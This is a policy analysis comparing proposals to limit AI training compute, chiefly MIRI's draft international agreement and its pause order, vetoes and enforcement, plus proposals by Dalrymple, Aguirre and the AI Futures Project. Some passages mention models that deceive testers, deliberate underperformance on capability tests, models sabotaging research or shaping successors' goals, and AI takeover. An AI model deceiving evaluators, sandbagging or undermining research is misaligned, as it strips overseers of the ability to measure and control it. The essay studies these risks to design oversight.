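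The lag in cyber ability seems to be longer, though it has been narrowing by one measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, AISI thinks open models could soon have cyber abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos.

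We can't convert a lag in months directly into a saving in computation, because a developer can also catch up by training a larger model. Imitation may also explain part of the catch-up. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from two closed American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). If it is true, GLM-5.2 is evidence of how fast developers can catch up, but very weak evidence of how soon a developer with no stronger model to distill would have reached the same capability.

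The lags indicate how long a new ability stays with the few companies that reach it first. If the gap is four to seven months and a treaty takes a year or two to negotiate, then by the time the treaty begins, anyone could already have downloaded models about as capable as the best closed ones were when talks started. Developers could use these models as teachers for smaller training runs, and a cap on new training would not take them away. For abilities that exist before the treaty, the faster catch-up rates therefore seem the safer planning assumption.

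These comparisons don't show whether a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, or less than 10²⁴, has already crossed a danger threshold set by its developer or a testing institute, because a lag measures a model against other models, not against a threshold. Answering that would require a reliable compute figure and a threshold test for the same model, including a test after fine-tuning, since anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it. When MIRI proposed its cap, it believed that even the frontier models of the time, which used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, were not yet dangerous in the sense the treaty is meant to address. It also noted that AI companies had begun to say they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. A model could reach a threshold for that kind of help long before one for superintelligence,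 and with less computation.

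## The MIRI draft agreement: a pause order inside a compute ban

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement of fifteen articles with notes on each. The draft also contains a one-sentence capability rule, under which an international body can pause a training run it has licensed. The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, they might remain the only members. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily inspecting and testing.

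On paper, a run must both stay under the cap and avoid alarming the technical body. But a run that reaches a dangerous capability below the cap stops only if the technical body chooses to pause it and neither the United States nor China vetoes the pause.

### What Article IV forbids and allows

Article IV sorts training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or inspection |
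| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

A "training run" here is nearly any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't escape the limits by moving work from one stage to another. The developer must count either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so using less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster, doesn't lower the count.

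The separate limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. Any training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the coalition can't take them back, but it can try to stop people from changing them much.

Inspectors only see post-training runs above 10²² FLOP, which weakens this limit. That threshold is 0.25 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, whereas Heim and Koessler put ordinary fine-tuning at about 1 per cent. A developer could therefore give R1 a modest round of fine-tuning without telling anyone. Article IV also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so the developer could arguably do another unreported round soon afterwards.

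Before a run in the monitored band starts, the host state must hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body may monitor progress, and the developer must supply checkpoints on request, including the final model.

The cap also has exceptions. The technical body can authorize activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These can include supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A judgement about a model's purpose and likely danger can therefore loosen the compute rule as well as tighten it.

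### Why the drafters chose compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they settled for compute because inspectors can apply a compute limit before the model exists. They also chose compute because a number leaves states less room to argue than a description does. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

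Choosing the compute cap was harder. Companies use scaling laws to predict a large model's average prediction error from smaller experiments. MIRI points out that a regulator would still have to connect that error to some real-world ability, and that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data. If a ban on algorithm research held for some years, the second problem would shrink, and the coalition might be able to set the cap on better evidence than it has at the start.

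The drafters don't object in principle to models somewhat more capable than today's, but they can't tell how much more capable would be too much, so they chose a cautious cap. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, and the gap leaves some room for methods to improve. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, obliging the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

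The MIRI draft agreement sets the monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP because models of that size have seemed harmless so far and hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. MIRI gave little weight to ease of detection, which would favour a higher threshold because a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run on 1,000.

The same reasoning explains why the capability rule is such a small part of the agreement. The drafters think that finding a dangerous ability in a checkpoint means finding it late. Scher and colleagues argue that the world shouldn't wait and pause later, because the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would need to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

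### Approved methods and banned research

Two further measures are meant to stop better methods from weakening the cap. One is the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains and which lists permitted architectures, training algorithms, post-training methods, and ways of selecting or generating data. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only these methods, and the inspectors check the training code against the list before they approve a run. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement, so an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be a sign of illegal research.

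This makes it less likely that a licensed run will surprise everyone. But it doesn't cover techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at some critical task. The list also doesn't help below 10²² FLOP, where inspectors never see the code.

The other measure, the research ban in Article VIII, restricts work that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed to get there. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The technical body decides which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Researchers could still work freely on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate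 modelling.

Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, and limiting one still lets the other advance. They worry that steady algorithmic gains would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, that a sudden advance like the transformer could come with hardly any warning, and that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute. They also note that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that far more efficient algorithms are yet to be found.

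The ban is harder to enforce if more people are able to break it. Each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers or place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The smaller figures are the relevant ones if important ideas need a large company's budget. However, Barnett found that half of the improvements he catalogued needed only modest computation, which suggests that many people outside those companies could also break the ban.

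If the list and the ban both worked, a licensed run would seldom cross a tripwire. The pause order matters when one of them fails or the cap was set too high.

### The pause order

The technical body can pause a training run or a class of runs under paragraph 2(e) of Article IV if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue.

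The power to pause is broad, and a pause order has no expiry date. The technical body can stop a licensed run even if it was approved at the start, along with every other licensed run that uses the same method as the one that caused alarm. It can act on behaviour as well as ability, so it could pause a model that deceives its testers before the model passes any test of dangerous skill.

But the technical body doesn't have to use this power, whereas paragraph 2(g) requires a state that discovers a run above the compute thresholds to report and halt it. It is odd that a halt is mandatory when a run exceeds the compute thresholds but discretionary when it shows a dangerous capability, since the drafters regard compute as a stand-in for capability.

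The agreement doesn't define "worrisome" either. A loose standard lets inspectors respond to an ability that nobody foresaw, whereas a fixed list of capability thresholds would go out of date, and developers could train models to stop just short of them. But a loose standard also gives a government with a valuable run at stake more room to dispute a pause. Because the agreement exists to prevent superintelligence, a government could say that a model good at breaking into computers is dangerous but not a step towards superintelligence. The drafters' notes on testing mention dangerous abilities in specific domains, so they presumably want the pause to cover these. However, the notes are not treaty text, and the drafters chose a numerical cap to avoid this sort of argument over wording.

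Monitoring is also optional. The technical body may watch a run and ask for checkpoints, but the draft sets no schedule and leaves the details to an annex that hasn't been written. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a technical body that asked for checkpoints every two weeks would see nothing of the run until it was over. The annex should probably set intervals in FLOP rather than days.

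The only criterion for resuming a paused run is that the technical body deems it safe. Scher and colleagues suggest much more demanding conditions for lifting the restrictions as a whole, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If the technical body held a single run to that standard, the pause would be effectively permanent.

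A pause order also leaves the developer free to run the checkpoint that prompted it, or to distil it into a smaller model using less than 10²² FLOP, which requires no report. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on running models would be more invasive. Article VII lets the technical body have chips switched off only when it can't otherwise be sure that nobody is using them for a prohibited activity, and running a model from a licensed run doesn't obviously count as a prohibited activity.

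### Tests that can lower the cap

The monitored band also helps the technical body recalibrate the thresholds, because Article XIII lets it test models from declared runs and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need changing. Some algorithmic progress may occur despite the ban on algorithm research, and the tests would show how much a developer can now do with a given amount of compute.

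A lower cap might also stop a run that is already under way. Article IV makes no exception for runs that inspectors approved under the old cap. On a plain reading, the run becomes illegal when its total compute passes the new cap, and the host state then has to halt it under paragraph 2(g). Lowering the cap would thus make the discretionary halt mandatory, but every harmless run above the new cap would have to stop too.

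The tests provide no information about runs below 10²² FLOP, because nobody declares those. If a new method made such runs dangerous, the coalition would have to learn of it from an informant, an intelligence service, or the model's effects. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds raised the extreme case of someone building superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. The commenter argued that nobody could realistically enforce a limit that low, so a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing it. If such a run were possible, the agreement's only real protection would be the research ban. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find even clusters of 16 H100s, the largest the agreement would leave unmonitored.

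### Who can block a pause

The Executive Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body. Article III makes no exception for pause orders, and no rule excludes a member from decisions about runs on its own territory, so the United States and China could each veto a pause on a domestic run. The veto covers the technical body's decisions in general, although a lawyer might argue that it covers only changes to technical rules, because the preceding clause refers to a veto over the body's recommendations. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that the technical body can decide quickly but that any Council member can veto its decisions.

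The result is that different steps have different defaults when the two powers disagree.

| Step | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run in the monitored band | Both powers' inspectors, in writing | The run does not start |
| Pause the run | The technical body, with no veto | The run continues |
| Resume the run after a pause | The technical body, with no veto | The run stays paused |
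| Lower the cap for up to 30 days | The Director-General, with no veto | The old cap applies |
| Keep the lower cap after 30 days | Both powers | The old cap returns |

Either power can prevent a run from starting, but neither can stop it on its own once it has begun. This seems backwards, because the evidence of danger is better during the run than before it. Inspectors have to approve a run before training starts, but the draft agreement includes no way for them to withdraw that approval later. Adding one would be a small change. Each power can already refuse to let the other's runs begin, so allowing each to shut them down at will would be less drastic than it sounds.

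A government that objects to the other's run has some leverage because it can refuse to approve the other's next run. This works as long as both expect to want more runs, but works badly if the current run has already produced something so valuable that its owner doesn't much care about the next one.

The objecting government would probably also know what the tests had found, although two articles conflict on this. Under Article X, the technical body passes all information it receives or generates to both governments. Under Article XIII, it may give states a summary of test results, and states get no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide whether a checkpoint counts as information. If it does, reporting a dangerous model to the technical body would give the rival government a copy.

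The Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lasts at most 30 days without the Council's approval. Either power could veto it sooner. If the Council deadlocks on day 30, the change lapses and the cap goes back to 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft agreement doesn't address whether the Director-General could then reissue the same change. A pause order has no time limit, so it would stay in force after the lapse, but a government that blocked the lower cap would presumably veto the pause as well.

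The draft is less clear about ordinary changes to the thresholds. Article XIV lets the technical body change them unless the Council vetoes the change. Under Article III, the body can only propose changes, which fail if the Council doesn't reach consensus. If Article XIV governs, a Council member that never replied would allow an ordinary reduction to stand but cause an emergency one to lapse. A careful Director-General would therefore start both procedures on the same day.

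As Scher and colleagues argue, the consensus rule protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But it makes tightening them equally hard, and a fixed cap becomes more permissive every year that methods improve. Returning to the old cap after a deadlock therefore loosens the limit in practice. The drafters could reverse the default, so that a lowered cap stays in force until both powers agree to raise it. But one official could then end most AI training with a single decision, and it's hard to imagine either government accepting that.

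Neither power can dismiss the Director-General alone, because removal also requires consensus, but either could refuse a second four-year term. The Director-General can also publish detailed findings if doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Publication may be the best answer to a government that protects its own training run, since a veto is of little use once the findings are public.

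### Disputes and the use of force

If a state suspects a violation, it notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaint can go to the Council, which has no deadline.

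The complaining state can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call, and in the meantime officials from another state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the Council can call an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China can each block one on its own territory. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

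Article XI does not suspend a run while the states argue about it. Five days is more than 40% of the time the largest permitted run would take on the 1,000 chips in the earlier calculation.

When the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the agreement calls Protective Actions. A finding presumably needs consensus too, in which case the two countries with the most computing power could each block a finding against themselves, and the rules would be much tougher on everyone else.

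Protective Actions are the last resort, and a state can take them without the Council's permission, though the Council reviews them afterwards. They include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other parties agree not to retaliate.

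These provisions fit the disputed case badly. A state may act against efforts to build superintelligence that violate the agreement, and Article II presumes that aim when a developer breaks the limits in Article IV without authorization. A licensed run below the cap has authorization and breaks no limit. If the technical body orders a pause and the developer carries on, the other power can make a good case that the run is now a violation. But if the host government vetoes the order, the run is lawful again, and Article XII gives little basis for attacking it. However, Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so fear of a strike outside the rules may restrain a government from using its veto.

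### The version published with the book

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had quite different voting rules. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty draft has the same thresholds and a nearly identical pause clause, but an International Superintelligence Agency would run the system under a council of fifteen. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and states would elect the other ten.

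| | Version published with the book | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary council decisions | Majority of members | Consensus, at first between the United States and China |
| No reply to a request to start a run | Counts as approval after 30 days | The run cannot start |
| Exceptions to the cap | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body, subject to veto |
| Emergency threshold after 30 days | Needs a majority to continue | Needs consensus to continue |
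| Challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Information about declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |
| Approved-methods list | None | Required above 10²² FLOP |

The book's version makes it easier to start a run. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, and states can appeal against excessive delays. Automatic approval would matter mainly if the agency had too many requests to keep up with, which is plausible because the number of developers able to afford a run of 10²² FLOP could be very large.

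It also makes it harder for one country to keep a dangerous run going, because no state has a veto. A government that wanted to overturn a pause on its own run would need a majority of the council. No state can veto a lowered cap either. The council spends up to 24 hours looking for consensus and then votes. With the minimum of ten members present and voting, six votes would keep the lower cap in force. If the vote fails, the old cap returns, as in the November version.

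For a run that crosses a tripwire below the cap, the best arrangement would combine the November draft's starting rule, which requires both the United States and China to approve a run, with the book's voting rule, which lets a majority keep it paused. But the two countries would have only two of the fifteen votes. Scher and colleagues reasonably insist that no agreement works without both of them, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. A narrower change might stand a better chance. The Council could keep its veto but suspend it for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, when the technical body pauses a run on a member's own territory. That would at least leave time for more tests.

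### Criticism, and what changed in 2026

Some of the published criticism concerns the level of the cap. One commenter on MIRI's explanation noted that 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's frontier AI law, so officials may consider it politically impossible. The commenter wanted the proposal to succeed, and suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the existing thresholds trigger duties while MIRI's would trigger a ban. But it does show how far the proposal is from current law, since the largest run MIRI would permit is well below the size at which the EU presumes a model to be dangerous.

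Scher and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal, including that centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority and transparency.

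Another objection is that the agreement leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a state that decided to break it could move fast. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The agreement keeps the chips so that people can still benefit from running existing models, and it relies on inspection and enforcement to deter cheating. Keeping the chips weakens the pause order in particular, because a paused run's chips and checkpoint would sit in the same building, and a government that defied the order could restart training the same day.

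Scher and colleagues also concede that the plan depends on large training runs remaining necessary. OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by computing for longer after training, were an early sign that this might change. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate.

Later publications have not changed the terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter paper under the same title in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026. They kept the same thresholds and referred readers to the 2025 version for the articles. MIRI's summary also repeats the thresholds, the vetoes and the 30-day limit on emergency changes. In that summary, the technical body can pause a run if it finds something alarming. This standard is no more definite than "worrisome", and the pause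 remains optional.

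## Three proposals that move the compute limit: Dalrymple, Aguirre and AI Futures

The MIRI draft lets the Director-General lower the compute cap quickly as an emergency measure, whereas three other proposals treat adjusting the limit as routine. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, would have a board of experts lower the limits when someone discovers a more efficient way to train. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would give that job to an international agency and make developers liable for harm caused by the most dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would measure how capable American companies' models are and adjust how much compute the companies may use to improve them.

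### Dalrymple's two thresholds

Dalrymple's *Compute Thresholds* is a short list of rules he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023. A run above the Frontier threshold may go ahead only with inspectors watching. The rules forbid runs above the higher Horizon threshold by default, which makes it a compute cap. Dalrymple doesn't suggest a number for either threshold.

The inspectors would work for a state or an international body, and none could have a past or present conflict of interest with the organization they inspect. They would test for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget. Fixing the share makes it harder for a developer to cut back on the tests.

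Inspectors can pause a run at any time if they see evidence that the model is becoming too dangerous for the safety precautions in place. Training from the same checkpoint might therefore have to stop at a company with ordinary computer security but not at one that trains its models in a sealed facility. A developer can resume a paused run by improving its precautions, unless the model has crossed a red line. Inspectors would need standards for judging the precautions, and Dalrymple admits that most of these don't exist yet. He wants them to cover cybersecurity, formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what it should) and determinism (whether repeating a computation gives the same result).

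The developer can appeal for permission to continue, which implies that the run stays paused during the appeal. Dalrymple doesn't say who hears the appeal or how long it can take. A slow appeal would cost the developer money but wouldn't let a dangerous run finish. Unlike in the MIRI draft, no government can veto the pause.

Training runs below the Frontier threshold have no inspectors who could order a pause. Dalrymple thinks evaluators can safely test these smaller models after training, as long as the models' outputs haven't yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. If better methods make a run of that size dangerous, the run will finish unless someone has already lowered the threshold so that inspectors can pause it.

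Both of Dalrymple's thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. The research group Forethought raises a related worry in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), about a US–China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project. The deal would pause software progress from around 2030 while the world kept building chips, so total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could advance much faster than if nobody had paused. Dalrymple's schedule makes a planned exit smoother but does less about a collapse, because unused compute still builds up if the limits rise more slowly than the supply of chips.

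The schedule also uses up the cap's margin sooner. If the limits rise by 0.1 per cent a day, or 44 per cent a year, and methods become 3 times as efficient each year, the effective compute allowed under the cap grows about 4.3-fold a year. A hundredfold margin then lasts 3.1 years, compared with 4.2 under a fixed cap.

Lowering the thresholds requires a vote by a neutral international board of experts. Dalrymple wants the process to be formal but very rapid, though he doesn't give a number of days. A discovery that affects compute efficiency triggers the process, so the board could act on a new training method before anyone has used it in a large run. If the board can't agree, the thresholds keep rising, because increases need no vote.

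It is unclear whether a lowered limit would apply to a run already under way. Dalrymple describes measuring the compute of a "proposed execution", which suggests a check before the run starts, but his Horizon threshold forbids execution itself, and a run is executing until it ends. Inspectors could pause the run if it looked dangerous, but not merely because it exceeded the new limit.

Getting permission for a run above the Horizon threshold is much harder than lowering the threshold. A supermajority of the expert board must find the case for the run's safety mechanisms convincing, and representatives of all parties to the rules must agree. Each government can therefore veto an exception to the cap, which favours caution.

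Dalrymple also counts compute unusually strictly. The total that counts towards the limit includes the training compute of every model a run builds on, directly or indirectly, back to September 2021. It also includes the compute for any model that generated some of the training data, so a distilled model's total includes its teacher's. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 at all, because R1 alone exceeds the cap. A regime that enforced this count could plan for the lower estimates of efficiency gains, because the highest estimates partly reflect what developers gain by learning from existing models.

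Enforcing it would be difficult. A developer can skip the accounting only by starting from random numbers and using data that provably existed before September 2021. Newer web text contains the output of many models, mostly unlabelled, and it's hard to see how a developer could trace all those models.

### Aguirre's caps and the liability beneath them

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), Aguirre proposed a worldwide limit on the compute used to train and run AI, and referred readers to Dalrymple for how to count it. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his later essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. He softens Dalrymple's counting rule by ending the trace wherever a human has significantly changed the material.

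Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times MIRI's, and he notes that no company had trained a model with that much compute when he wrote. He also sets a speed limit, which neither MIRI nor Dalrymple does, to restrict how much a developer can get out of a permitted model by running it faster. The limit is generous. In 2023, Aguirre estimated that a system like GPT-4 needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, and the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is at least 10,000 times that.

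Aguirre intends the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a highly capable, general and autonomous system, from causing serious harm. He also concedes that better algorithms may require a lower cap, or make compute largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on capability or risk. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a cap wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend.

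An international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe, for instance because developers could prove their systems safe. The essay's *Appendixes* describe how governments would set up the agency. The US government would first ask companies not to start new runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and would mandate controls on large clusters of chips. Negotiations for the agency would follow. Aguirre doesn't say what evidence the agency would need before lowering the limit, how it would vote or how long it could take.

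The initial request covers only new runs, so one already under way could continue. Later, the agency could stop runs partway by technical means. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly a thousand H100 chips, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. If each permission covered only a small amount of computation, the governor could halt a run by withholding the next one. Aguirre says in the 2023 version that the agency should remain able to shut down advanced systems if necessary, but he doesn't say whether a lowered limit should apply to a run that began under a higher one.

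If the agency lowered the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, it would also have to change the hardware controls, extending the permission system to much smaller clusters at the same time. A cluster just below 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would reach 10²⁴ in under two weeks.

Aguirre relies on liability to deal with AGI below the cap. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. He would apply this to creating and operating highly capable, general and autonomous systems. Everyone responsible for such a system would be jointly liable. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

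Systems that obey the compute limit can face this liability, but many would be exempt. Aguirre offers several safe harbours, which return a developer to ordinary fault-based liability. One covers weak, narrow or passive systems, and another covers systems with strong safety guarantees. A third covers models trained and operated below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, or at most 10²⁶ FLOP in training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in use. To claim the third, a developer only has to supply credible estimates of both figures.

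| Training compute of a highly capable, general and autonomous system | Liability if the developer has no other safe harbour |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Ordinary, based on fault, if the system also runs slowly enough |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Strict, though the run is under the cap |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | The cap forbids the run |

The exemption in the first row seems like a mistake if methods keep improving. As the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, more of these systems qualify for it. Aguirre ties the threshold to the caps, so lowering a cap to 10²⁶ FLOP should bring the exemption down to 10²⁵ or less. Until the agency lowers the cap, the developers who benefit most from better methods are the least exposed to strict liability.

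Even where strict liability applies, it doesn't stop a training run. Nobody can claim damages over a checkpoint that hasn't harmed anyone, and Aguirre accepts that lawsuits take years. He hopes the prospect of liability will persuade companies not to build AGI until they can make it safe.

Two other parts of Aguirre's plan are more useful in the disputed case. He wants a law that lets judges halt training that endangers the public. The compute safe harbour wouldn't obviously prevent such an order, since it concerns only strict liability. He also proposes safety tiers based on what a system can do. A national authority would have to approve a developer's safety and security plan before the developer trained any system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, whatever its size. But a developer may not know in advance that a run will produce such a system. If the abilities appear halfway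 through, the plan has no rule that automatically stops the run, so someone would have to go to court while training continued.

### AI Futures and measured capability

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. Shortly before, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. The project calls its ideas tentative and says it spent most of a week on them.

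The AI Futures Project would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than capping any single run. It offers four options, starting with the simplest.

1. The government orders a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. It could do this by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
2. Companies must spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for improving capabilities. These figures are examples.
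3. Companies may use only older or less capable models to help with AI research.
4. Companies must keep their estimated risk below a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The project recommends either the second or the third option, not both. The first would stop a run already under way by leaving it no compute. Under the second, a company could continue a run only within its remaining share. A run that had been using half the company's compute would take ten times as long on 5 per cent. A limit set as a share also grows with the company, since buying twice as many chips doubles the compute available for research.

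Auditors would measure the capabilities of released and internal models, and the government would use the results to adjust the shares. The project suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but preferably with private tests and more emphasis on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. It doesn't specify what score would trigger a change or how soon the government would have to act.

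An index of this kind tracks general progress better than it detects a particular danger. A model could become seriously good at hacking while its overall score stayed on trend. A change of pace also takes time to show up in the index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but the 90 per cent interval for a single model can be wide. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs from 142.6 to 147.3, which is about four months of progress at that rate.

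Measures can also disagree. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports in its August 2026 study of automated AI research that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models setting a new, faster trend. Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up. A government using Anthropic's measure might have tightened the compute shares that month, while one using Epoch AI's would have had no reason to.

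Companies might also deliberately make their models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning models on research tasks and by having AI systems review the companies' work for signs of it. That seems plausible if auditors have full access. Readers of the project's post pointed out that companies give auditors access voluntarily today, so a company could withdraw it once an audit threatened to constrain its training.

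Unlike the first two, the third option can use a date as its trigger. In the project's preferred version, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent pace of progress, such a model would be around 10 points behind on Epoch AI's index. The alternative would set a fixed maximum index score for any model used for research.

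Neither version stops a run that reaches a dangerous ability. The company could finish the model and sell access to it, but couldn't immediately use it to build the next one. The project likes this rule because it delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals, and because it slows progress most when AI research is accelerating fastest. One reader objected that it's hard to say when training ends, since developers keep updating their models. A developer could perhaps declare a model finished, start the nine-month waiting period, and then keep improving the model and call the changes maintenance.

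The fourth option comes closest to a capability tripwire. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk over a coming period. To score well, a company might need a credible plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, including who decides how to respond. The project considers this the best option if governments can carry it out well. It lets a company continue if it can show that a more capable model is safe, and it targets the periods when speed is most dangerous. But the estimates are subjective, companies would press assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

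Getting any of these rules into force could take a long time. The project thinks the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. But a reader replied that no existing statute clearly allows it, that writing a regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and that a new law plus a regulation would take four to six years. Others answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that supporters of an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes it needs after the November 2026 elections, but would struggle to override a presidential veto.

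Members of the project have since simplified the proposal. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that auditors verify the figures, and that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself, by a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up something more durable.

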